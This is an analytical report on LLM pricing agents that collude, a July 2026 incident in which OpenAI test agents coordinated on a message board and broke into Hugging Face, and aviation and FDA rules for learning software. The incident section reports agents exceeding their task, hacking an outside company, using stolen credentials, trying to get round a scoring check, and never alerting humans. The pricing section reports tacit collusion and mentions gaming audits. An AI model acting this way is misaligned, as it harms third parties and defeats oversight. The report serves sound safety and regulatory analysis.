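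The researchers told each agent to maximise its user's long-run profit. They did not suggest cooperating with the competitor or punishing it, or mention that the competitor was also a computer program. They compared two versions of the instructions, which differed only in a few closing lines:

- The profit prompt told the agent to explore different strategies but not to "take actions which undermine profitability".
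- The undercutting prompt encouraged riskier exploration and reminded the agent that a price below the competitor's usually sells more.

Over 21 runs with each prompt, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit 28.6, which gives a profit gain of 0.55. The profit prompt led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. A shopkeeper would probably find nothing wrong with either prompt. The reminder in the undercutting prompt did not supply missing knowledge, since agents with either prompt always answered yes when asked 20 times whether a lower price than the competitor's would typically sell more.

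To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers reset finished runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. The new price was 0.039 higher on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The researchers had also erased some other notes, which might have affected the result. But when they erased the same notes and inserted a sentence in favour of undercutting, the price fell by 0.038, so the content of the notes evidently mattered.

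The evidence of punishment is much weaker than for Q-learning. For every 0.10 a rival cut from its price, agents with the profit prompt charged about 0.01 less in the next round, and those with the undercutting prompt about 0.002 less. Both reactions are small compared with the Q-learning programs' 13% cuts. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

Here too, an agent's results depended on its rival. When an agent with the profit prompt faced one with the undercutting prompt, it charged less than it did against another agent with the profit prompt, and it earned less than its rival. Both still earned more than they would have under competition. A seller therefore has some incentive to choose more aggressive instructions, which might limit collusion in practice, though the undercutting prompt did not eliminate collusion in this experiment.

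Tests of a single agent did not suggest these results. Before the main experiment, the researchers tested whether GPT-4 could find the best price in a market without competitors. It did so in all three runs, which they took as a sign of competence. When they asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no and pointed out that collusion is illegal in many places.

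### Newer models and other markets

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using only the profit prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.19, a profit gain of 0.43. The median profit was 29.19, a gain of 0.60, so some poor runs pulled the average down. The newer model earned less than GPT-4 had with the same prompt, but it kept prices well above the competitive level.

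Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. The profit prompt again led to higher prices, but the effect was weaker. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit prompt and 29% with the undercutting prompt, where the average price was below that level. High prices therefore depend on the underlying model as well as on the instructions and the rival, so a seller who changes any of these cannot rely on an earlier test.

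Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose how much of several products to sell, and each came to concentrate on different products without being told to. Fish and colleagues let their agents communicate only through prices, and cite an Andon Labs experiment in which agents with other ways to communicate used them to collude.

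### How far the objections go

An obvious objection to the Q-learning results is that learning takes too long. At settings in the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. If they changed prices every five minutes, that would take eight years, and few markets stay the same for that long. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise much earlier and that companies can train programs in simulations before using them. Their rematching experiment weakens the second reply, because most of what a program had learned about coordinating applied only to its old partner. Language models are a better answer to the objection, since 300 rounds at the same pace take 25 hours.

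Critics also point out that the simulated markets are simple. Calvano and colleagues varied one feature at a time, whereas real markets differ in many ways at once. They did not include lasting changes in one seller's costs that its rival could not observe. With such changes, the rival would struggle to tell whether a price cut was meant to take its customers or merely reflected lower costs, and might not know when to punish. The German study partly answers this objection because it uses a real market, but it cannot confirm that the stations' programs learned the way the simulated ones did.

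The most technical dispute concerns the learning rule. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed that Q-learning programs can reach very different prices if they are also given the information that customers buy less when prices rise. A program with this information can also update its entries for prices it did not charge, while an ordinary Q-learning program updates only the entry for the price it chose. Den Boer and colleagues, as quoted by Hartline, Long and Zhang, concluded that the 2020 simulations "do not give sufficient evidence" that such programs systematically learn to collude. Abada and Lambin suggested that seemingly collusive prices can result from too little exploration.

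Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, replied to Asker and co-authors that the difference comes from how the programs explore, and that programs that explore at random do learn to collude. Their 2020 results also count against the idea that the programs had merely failed to learn. In about half the sessions, each program's strategy was the best reply to the other's. In the rest, it was usually close to the best, and the average loss from choosing a worse reply was about 0.2%.

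These replies establish that collusion can arise even between programs that learn fairly well. They do not show that it arises under most learning rules or that many companies use such programs. Developers choose the learning rule, so if one rule leads to high prices and another does not, they can prevent some of the problem before release.

### Testing programs together

An auditor can run a group of pricing programs together in a simulated market to see how they will behave. Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities could demand companies' pricing programs and test them in a close copy of their industry, which was never possible with human managers. Such tests can be inexpensive, as Garra spent roughly $100 on his entire set of experiments.

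A developer can start with a simpler test, running several copies of its own program against each other. This would have revealed the high prices in all the main experiments above, since those experiments used identical programs or models. It seems a reasonable minimum before any such program goes on sale.

Testing against other companies' programs is harder, because a developer normally has no access to them. An authority might have access, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If programs can also face copies of themselves, ten programs form 55 different pairs and 220 groups of three. A new version of any one program would make about a fifth of the tests on pairs and a quarter of the tests on groups of three out of date.

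Hartline, Long and Zhang add that a simulation covers only a tiny share of the situations a program may meet in use. A company could also design its program to behave well under test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. These limits apply to many kinds of software, but they are more serious here because the situations a simulation leaves out include the learned behaviour of competitors.

Joint simulations are also useful for comparing remedies. When Garra added a warning to the agents' prompts, fewer of them charged high prices, but some still did. Deducting expected damages from their profits brought prices near the competitive level even with the profit prompt. Adding another seller that chose its prices at random had the largest effect. These preliminary results from one model suggest that changing what agents earn works better than telling them how to behave.

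### Checking prices for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose a check for collusion that uses real market prices and does not require access to the pricing program. It measures regret, the extra profit a seller could have made by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. A competing seller should have little regret after a while, because it learns the best price to charge against its rivals. A colluding seller keeps passing up the profit it could make by cutting its price, so its regret remains high.

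In their example, one seller has a cost of 0.1 and the other a cost of 0.2, and customers value each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. Calculating the first seller's profit per customer from their formula gives these results:

| First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (competitive) | 0.55 (competitive) | 0.160 |
| 0.60 (collusive) | 0.66 (collusive) | 0.171 |
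| 0.52 (best reply) | 0.66 (collusive) | 0.177 |

Colluding earns the first seller more than competing would, but cutting its price to 0.52 would earn it still more that day. Its regret is 0.177 − 0.171 = 0.006 per customer, or between 3% and 4% of its profit. If the regret persists over many rounds, the seller is probably not competing. Because the regret is small, the auditor needs a lot of data to distinguish it from chance.

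The researchers use a strict version called calibrated regret. For each price the seller charged, the auditor checks whether another price would have done better on those occasions. Comparing the seller's results with the best single price is too lenient, because a seller that can recognise customers with little to spend might offer them a discount, charge everyone else a collusive price, and still earn more than any single price would have.

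An auditor cannot observe what customers would have bought at prices that nobody charged. The original method therefore required the program to occasionally charge every possible price and to record the probability of each. Hartline, Wang and Zhang later relaxed this requirement. Where the regret is uncertain, their method assumes the highest regret consistent with the data, so a seller passes only if even that is low.

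Uncertainty about costs is a more serious weakness. In the example, a price of 0.60 would be the best reply to 0.66 if the first seller's cost were about 0.26 instead of 0.1, so an auditor who considered 0.26 plausible would find no regret. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with Q-learning programs that had settled on high prices. The programs failed the audit when the auditor knew the sellers' costs fairly precisely, but could pass when the assumed range of costs extended far above the true cost. Someone would have to investigate what costs are reasonable in each industry.

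A seller can pass this audit whatever its rivals do, and some learning methods are mathematically proven to shrink their calibrated regret towards zero against any competitors. A developer could therefore establish something valuable about a single program before release, which somewhat weakens the case for checking it later. But passing the audit does not guarantee competitive prices in the market. If every seller passes, prices approach an equilibrium in which no seller gains by changing only its own price. When only one seller passes, its rivals may still keep prices high, which raises the most profitable price for that seller too.

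For programs without such a proof, the audit has to continue while they are in use. Hartline, Wang and Zhang stress that the audit evaluates one run of a program rather than the program itself, so the same software could pass in one town and fail in another. A check every few months would probably be often enough, because overcharging builds up gradually and an authority can estimate the damage afterwards. But the developer has to decide before release to record every price, the sales that followed, and the probabilities the program used to choose the price, since an auditor cannot reconstruct those later.

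## The agents that shared methods in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

Pricing programs influence one another only through their prices, but agents that can exchange text can share whole methods. A large group of agents did this in July 2026 during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they found a place to leave messages for one another, divided up the work, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

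Two reports published on 26 August describe what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. OpenAI's technical report also covers the models' training and the security failures.

### From one request for help to 1,200 agents

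The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, in each of which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could work for days. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on a research model, never meant for release, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

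Some tasks were impossible by accident, because the specified flaw could not give the agent what it needed. OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task ((0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47).

The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

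### How methods and mistakes spread

The agents' use of mailboxes shows how a convention spread. By 9 July the board had so many entries that replies were hard to find. One agent created a folder, or mailbox, for its own messages and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent, apparently independently, created its own mailbox and asked others to reply there. The first reply came another five hours later. Later that day a third agent opened a mailbox, and within about seven minutes a fourth had looked at it and copied the pattern. Wijk and colleagues count about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes by the end of 13 July.

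Ease of use seems to have mattered more to whose version of a method spread than who found it first. At least three agents had worked out one technique before the agent whose version spread. That later agent posted ready-made code with instructions, which two of the earlier agents do not seem to have done. The third stopped running seconds after working out the technique. The order is slightly uncertain because the investigators had to reconstruct most of the timestamps.

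The method for attacking Hugging Face spread much faster. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on the company's servers. A second agent repeated the attack and posted its results. The share of agents on the board taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90% within the day.

Mistakes also spread among the agents. They had concluded from a published paper on the benchmark that the scoring included a strict check, and no agent on the board could verify this. Much of the group's work, including the attack, was an attempt to learn about or get round this check, which OpenAI had not installed.

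### How roles and goals spread

The agent that started the board was running out of budget when another agent with the same task arrived on 9 July. The first agent handed over its notes, and the new agent became the main coordinator. While active, the new agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Other agents became recruiters, led projects, or specialised in one part of the attack.

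Agents adopted commands such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to avoid interfering with one another, but these worked unevenly. When the agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding, a teammate looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only when nobody objected. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, then went ahead.

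It is harder to tell how far goals spread. Recruiters asked agents to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but might help the group. One agent, which still had a very large budget, noted that ending its run would forfeit its chance of success, but it agreed after others urged it to go ahead. Another, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident*, wrote: "Task originally exploit challenge; we’ve diverged into swarm/auxiliary."

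However, most agents did not need to change their goal to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The table shows the main reasons, and an agent could have more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
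| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and an agent's written reasoning may not have caused its action. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that the board mostly gave agents a new way to pursue a goal they already had. Only a minority mentioned assignments or helping others.

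### The agents that declined

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that identified the activity as malicious and took no part in it. Another refrained from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen login details.

The clearest case of restraint came from the group's own rules. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset, and asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The second agent had found the way into Hugging Face's servers and was leading that break-in when it objected.

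A refusal protects much less in a group than when an agent works alone. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports OpenAI's finding that when some agents objected on ethical grounds, others continued in their place. If 95% of 1,200 agents refused, 60 would still be available to continue the work.

No agent alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some observed that they had no way to contact anyone, but none looked for a way to do so.

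### What the group could do that one agent could not

A lone agent can learn only from experiments it survives. On the board, agents near the end of their budgets ran risky experiments, and the rest learned from the results. One agent announced such an experiment and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, others had concluded that its run was over and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

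Sharing also makes rare discoveries common. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a particular weakness. A tester who examines one agent will almost certainly not see it find the weakness. Among 1,200 agents working independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 70% (1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 0.70). If that agent posts its discovery, all 1,200 have it.

Wijk and colleagues believe that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached several of the group's milestones alone, but they say they would need further experiments to judge how hard the milestones were. The agents did not achieve their main aim in the period studied, and some of the coordination may have distracted them. Nobody has published a comparison with the same agents working alone for as long, so the size of the group's advantage is unknown.

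### Shared text and earlier training

The July runs were evaluations, in which a developer measures a model without training it. The weights therefore almost certainly stayed fixed, and what agents learned from one another passed through text. The earlier formula for an agent with a memory, y = π([x; M(x)]), still applies if M is replaced with B, the board:

yᵢ = π([xᵢ; B(xᵢ)])

Each agent i had its own task xᵢ and read the parts of the board B it found relevant. Every agent could write to B, so one agent's lesson could change the behaviour of hundreds of others within hours, and the lesson would remain even if that agent were deleted.

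What the agents learned could even pass to a different model. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on another internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to OpenAI's systems.

The agents' weights are still part of the explanation, because earlier training had changed them. During training runs in May, agents that lacked a file or a tool began leaving notes for other agents. OpenAI found that training sometimes rewarded this improvised collaboration, and thinks it grew out of legitimate practice with an official collaboration tool. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

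In early July, after an outage, OpenAI replaced the system that held an earlier board, which erased every message. This accidental test helps to separate the two kinds of learning. By 8 July, agents had built a new board in a different way. They had to work out conventions such as mailboxes again, but they still tended to look for other agents. Training is the most likely reason, although an agent stuck on an impossible task might have thought of looking for others anyway.

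Similar behaviour occurred elsewhere. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* describes a board used in May and June by agents apparently linked to OpenAI. At one stage the agents were creating about 400 pages a day, while the site's moderator was deleting about 100 a day.

### How much the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The roughly 285 transcripts they had by the second visit covered about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit they received a set of about 1,300, which they estimate covered a little over 90%. They tested this estimate by picking 100 messages at random and searching for the agent action that produced each one, and found it for 93. Some of the records were unreliable.

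The three investigators could not read so much text, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators say they cannot rule out that it misled them deliberately. They could not question the main research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

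The terms of the investigation are also open to criticism. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and commented on drafts. It did not pay the investigators but gave them about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The investigators acknowledge that their wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

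Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all their data came from that week. More seriously, the agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The public depends on OpenAI's own account for both. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticises that account for quoting almost none of the agents' reasoning.

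### Containment, training or interaction

Engadget attributes the incident essentially to a failure of safeguards. On this reading, OpenAI trained a model to persist, sometimes rewarded it for cheating, gave it impossible tasks, and put it in an environment it could escape. The messages between agents would then be a symptom of that failure.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to break into outside systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of a commercial product. If that preliminary result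 holds, ordinary safeguards might have prevented the attack whether or not the agents could communicate.

But poor containment does not explain why hundreds of agents turned to the same target on the same day. Their weights and kinds of task were the same on 10 July and 11 July, and the main difference was what they could read on the board. Working time is another possible explanation, since OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked, but agents that first reached the board during the attack also joined the attack very quickly. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another among the main causes.

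Liu and colleagues' test with posts from Moltbook suggested that reading other agents' messages is not always harmful. But the Hugging Face agents had unusually strong reasons to act on what they read, because most were stuck and could find a way to proceed on the board.

Most plausibly, training and weak containment made an attack possible, and interaction between the agents determined its scale and direction. The incident therefore only partly supports lifecycle standards. A standard that applied only when a product went on sale would not have covered it, because it happened during testing and involved a model that OpenAI did not intend to sell. It also followed two months of warnings that agents were leaving one another messages. A competent tester could have foreseen the messages, though perhaps not what the group would do with them.

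### Assessing a group of agents

Joint tests, like those proposed for pricing programs, could also measure what communication adds. A tester could run the same agents on the same tasks in a sealed environment with no way to communicate, with an empty message board, and with a board that already contains suggestions to cheat. The difference between the first two conditions would measure the effect of interaction, and the third would show how readily agents follow a bad example. The third condition needs only one agent and a set of prepared messages, so it is easy to repeat for every new version, but it cannot show what a large group would invent.

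Safeguards that work well for one agent can fail at scale, so the number of agents in the test matters. In the earlier illustration, a hundredfold improvement would cut each agent's chance of finding the weakness to one in 100,000. The chance that at least one agent finds it would then fall from 70% to about 1.2% in a group of 1,200, but it would still be 63% in a group of 100,000. A certificate for a group should therefore state the largest number of agents it covers and the channels through which they may communicate.

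Assessors also need to know which agent did what. On the board, anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some agents began adding digital signatures to their messages, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A developer could instead give every agent a fixed identity tied to its model version, task and permissions. An engineer who found a harmful method could then trace which agents had adopted it. But a signature proves only who sent an instruction, not whether the sender had the authority to give it.

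A group's certificate should lapse when anything it depends on changes, such as the models in the group, their tools or the contents of a shared memory. OpenAI similarly argues that establishing security guarantees once is not enough, and that organisations should continuously use their own AI agents to try to break them. Developers could not run a full group test after every new message, so they would have to limit what agents may share without review or accept that the certificate covers only the starting conditions.

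Even frequent renewal would have been too slow to stop this attack. The agents went from reading files to controlling parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure in less than a day. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the breach until 20 July.

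## How aviation and medical-device regulators treat software that learns

The draft standard for machine learning in aircraft excludes any model that learns while in use. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers list planned changes to a device and approves the limits within which they may make them. Both approaches are meant to keep the version in use close to one that somebody has tested.

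### The aviation rules in 2026

EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Existing standards for aircraft software call for engineers to trace each piece of source code back to a requirement. They cannot do this for a neural network, because training sets its weights and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Engineers also routinely add tests until every part of the code has run. This check is nearly useless for a neural network, because almost any input uses every neuron, so one test can reach 100% coverage.

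The committee's new standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 by SAE, therefore concentrates on how developers choose data, train a model and test it. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to US aviation officials, describes the limits of the first issue. That issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only "non-adaptive" models, which stop learning before they enter service. The committee says it excluded learning in use to limit risk. Once in service, a model is treated as software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified.

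The first issue also covers nothing above level C on aviation's scale from A to E, so manufacturers could not use it for equipment whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic (levels A and B).

The standard is late. SAE's first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. An analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027. A later issue of the standard could allow reinforcement learning without allowing learning in flight, because a developer can finish the trial and error in a simulator.

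The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, is writing its own rules. Soudain, in *EASA Concept Paper*, classifies learning methods by how a model trains. Issue 02 covers supervised learning in depth, sets some first objectives for unsupervised learning (which needs no labels) and leaves reinforcement learning for later. A developer could stop or continue training after approval with any of the three methods, so the classification does not by itself settle whether a model may keep learning. But Soudain expects to draw on the joint standard for acceptable ways to comply, and a manufacturer that follows it has to freeze its model.

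EASA began to turn the guidance into rules in November 2025, when it published the proposal NPA 2025-07. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and EASA planned a second one in 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA (2026) has also drafted Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the person responsible may be far away or absent. Neither the proposals nor the draft is binding yet.

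### The case for freezing

The best argument for freezing a model is that the aircraft then flies with the model the regulator approved. In the update rule, f leaves the weights unchanged after every flight (θ′ = θ), so every aircraft has the same weights, whatever conditions it has flown in.

Freezing the model also lets evidence accumulate. To show with 95% confidence that a fault occurs less than once in 100,000 flight hours, a manufacturer needs about 300,000 hours without the fault (0.99999^300,000 ≈ 0.05). A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take a year to fly that many hours. If flights last two hours and the model changes after each one, those hours come from 150,000 slightly different versions, each flown only once. The earlier hours could still count as evidence, but somebody would have to show that all the changes since then were too small to matter.

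After an accident, investigators can feed the recorded inputs into an identical copy of a frozen model and see what it does. Aircraft running the same frozen model share its faults, which is dangerous but also means that one correction repairs the whole fleet. Nobody can corrupt a frozen model with misleading experience, the way customers corrupted the agent that learned to give refunds.

A manufacturer can still improve a frozen system by collecting data from flights, training a new version on the ground and asking for approval. This is the same slow loop as ChatGPT's, except that an outside body decides whether to release the new version.

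Even then, engineers have to confirm that the model on board is the one that was approved. Developers usually train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small one in the aircraft, which can introduce slight differences.

### What freezing leaves open

A frozen model can get worse because its surroundings change. Suppose a model on board recognises runways from a camera image. It finds 99% of runways with older lamps but only 80% of those with a new type, which was rare when the manufacturer collected its data. (The example and its figures are invented.)

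- At approval, 5% of runways have the new lamps, and the model finds 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 80% ≈ 98% of all runways.
- Five years later, 40% have them, and it finds 0.60 × 99% + 0.40 × 80% ≈ 91%.

The share of runways that the model misses has more than quadrupled, although its weights have not changed. Reporting the approval test's results separately for each kind of lamp could have revealed the weakness, but the test could not have shown how quickly airports would replace their lamps.

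Other actors can have a similar effect. A pricing program's results can change when a rival adopts one too, as in the German petrol study, and freezing the first program would not prevent that. Pilots who have seen a system work for a thousand flights may check it less carefully, so the same error would do more damage.

Freezing the weights is also not enough for agents that read text, as the Hugging Face attack illustrates. To freeze such an agent, a regulator would have to fix its memory, tools and workflow as well, and control what other agents can write to it. That is easy for a program whose only input is a camera, but much harder for an assistant whose job is to read messages.

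EASA expects safety checks to continue after approval. Its concept paper asks for systems to record data for continuous safety monitoring and accident investigation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) described its approach as "risk-based and life-cycle oriented". Freezing a model is therefore compatible with lifecycle standards, and it makes the later checks simpler. If a frozen model's results decline in service, the cause must lie in its inputs, its surroundings or the equipment it runs on. With a learning model, engineers would also have to consider the learning.

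### Approving changes in advance

American rules for medical devices started from a similar assumption. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a significant change. This requirement works for a hip implant, but it discourages a company from retraining a model whenever it obtains better data.

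In 2019 the FDA proposed predetermined change control plans, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in the plan without applying again. The EU AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider foresaw in its first assessment.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

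1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards. It also states how often changes will occur, whether software or people will make them, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance.
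3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and then of all the changes together.

The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025, and the FDA's summary of the current version describes the same three parts.

The FDA wants the manufacturer to compare each new version with the original device as well as the previous version, so that small losses cannot add up unnoticed. The impact assessment also has to cover how one change affects another. Such interactions mattered in OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT.

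The permitted changes fall into three groups. A manufacturer may improve accuracy by retraining on new data of the same type from the same kind of patients. It may extend the device to new sources of that data, such as another make of scanner, or sometimes add a simple input like age. It may also adapt the device to a particular group within the population that the FDA has already approved. The plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA illustrates the boundary with imaginary devices, including these:

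| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within a set margin | Predicting that a patient will become unstable before it happens |
| Skin-lesion software | Use on two more smartphones with good enough cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with one condition | The same retraining, but judged against a different reference standard |
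| Feeding-tube X-ray software | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |

The ventilator example shows that the manufacturer must make even a listed change in the way the protocol describes. The guidance is only advice, but a device that departs from its authorised plan is generally considered adulterated and misbranded under the law, and the FDA can seize it or go to court.

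### An X-ray program and a new machine

The feeding-tube software reads chest X-rays and moves those that seem to show a misplaced tube to the front of a radiologist's queue. The FDA leaves the figures in this example blank, so the figures below are invented.

The original version finds 90% of misplaced tubes on the X-ray machines the manufacturer designed it for. Hospitals are buying a new machine with sharper images, and the plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model for it. The protocol requires test images from hospitals that supplied none of the training images. It also requires that, on each type of machine, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity be at least 87%, three points below the original's 90%. The retrained version meets a similar limit for false alarms. Its results on misplaced tubes are as follows.

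| X-ray machines | Tubes found | Sensitivity | Lower end of interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 368 of 400 | 92% | 89.3% | pass |
| Older | 352 of 400 | 88% | 84.8% | fail |
| Both together | 720 of 800 | 90% | 87.9% | would pass |

The retrained model does well on the new machine but may have become worse on the older ones. A manufacturer that looked only at the combined performance figure would have released it. This is why the FDA asks for evidence that a change has not worsened any part of the device's performance it was not meant to affect.

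Under the guidance, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. It may repeat the test if the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as mislabelled images. Repeating the test until a version passes would defeat its purpose. A version with a true sensitivity of only 87% has about a 2.5% chance of passing this limit in a single test. If the manufacturer tested ten such versions on fresh images, the chance that at least one would pass would be 22% (1 − 0.975^10).

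Strict limits can also lead to harmless updates being rejected. With 400 images, even a version exactly as good as the original would fail about half the time, so the manufacturer may have just rejected such an update. With 1,600 images, an equally good version would pass about 97% of the time, but that many images are hard to collect because misplaced tubes are fairly rare and experts have to confirm each one.

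Until a version passes, hospitals keep the original software for their older machines, and images from the new machine stay in the ordinary queue. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for rolling back an update after release. The plan could require every hospital to return to the previous version if the updated software finds fewer than 85% of the first 200 confirmed misplaced tubes. That rule works here because a radiologist eventually reads every X-ray and discovers what the software missed, a check that many devices lack.

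### Devices that change their own data

Retraining on recent data can go wrong even when a manufacturer follows its plan exactly, because a useful device changes what happens to patients. The following example is also invented.

A hospital's warning system checks for a blood pressure pattern. Of every 1,000 patients with the pattern, 300 would deteriorate without extra treatment. The system estimates their risk at 30%, which is above its 20% threshold, so it alerts the staff. Prompt treatment prevents 200 of the 300 cases, and the hospital's records therefore show that 100 of 1,000 patients deteriorated. The manufacturer retrains the model on those records. The new version estimates the risk at 10% and does not alert the staff, so patients no longer get the extra treatment and 300 of every 1,000 deteriorate.

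An acceptance test on recent records would not catch the mistake. The new version predicts that 10% of these patients will deteriorate, and in the records 10% did, so it looks better calibrated than the original, which predicted 30%. Some of the FDA's general advice is sensible but could make matters worse here. The agency suggests that a manufacturer might retrain when it observes drift, and wants newer data to supplement or replace older data so that results reflect current care. This advice suits drift caused by a new X-ray machine, but in this hospital the drift is a sign that the system works.

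The problem can also spread between products, even when each company follows its plan. Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated hospital models that change the data on which they and other models depend. For example, if another company trained a model on the same hospital's records, that model would also learn that the blood-pressure pattern is fairly harmless. Its predictions would stay accurate only as long as the first system kept running.

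A manufacturer can reduce the risk by recording which patients triggered an alert and what the staff did about it. Analysts can then estimate what would have happened without the alert, although that is difficult if nearly everyone with the pattern received treatment. The manufacturer can also keep records from before the system was introduced as a separate test set. The silent version would fail on those records, because 30% of the patients with the pattern deteriorated. But old records become less relevant as medicine changes, so if the two test sets disagree, somebody has to decide whether the difference is due to better care in general or to the device.

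### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use these plans so far. Patryk Dabek of Washington University and colleagues found that 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had a plan (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The share may be growing, since IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, puts it at 10.2% of new clearances by 2025, though the two counts may define the devices differently.

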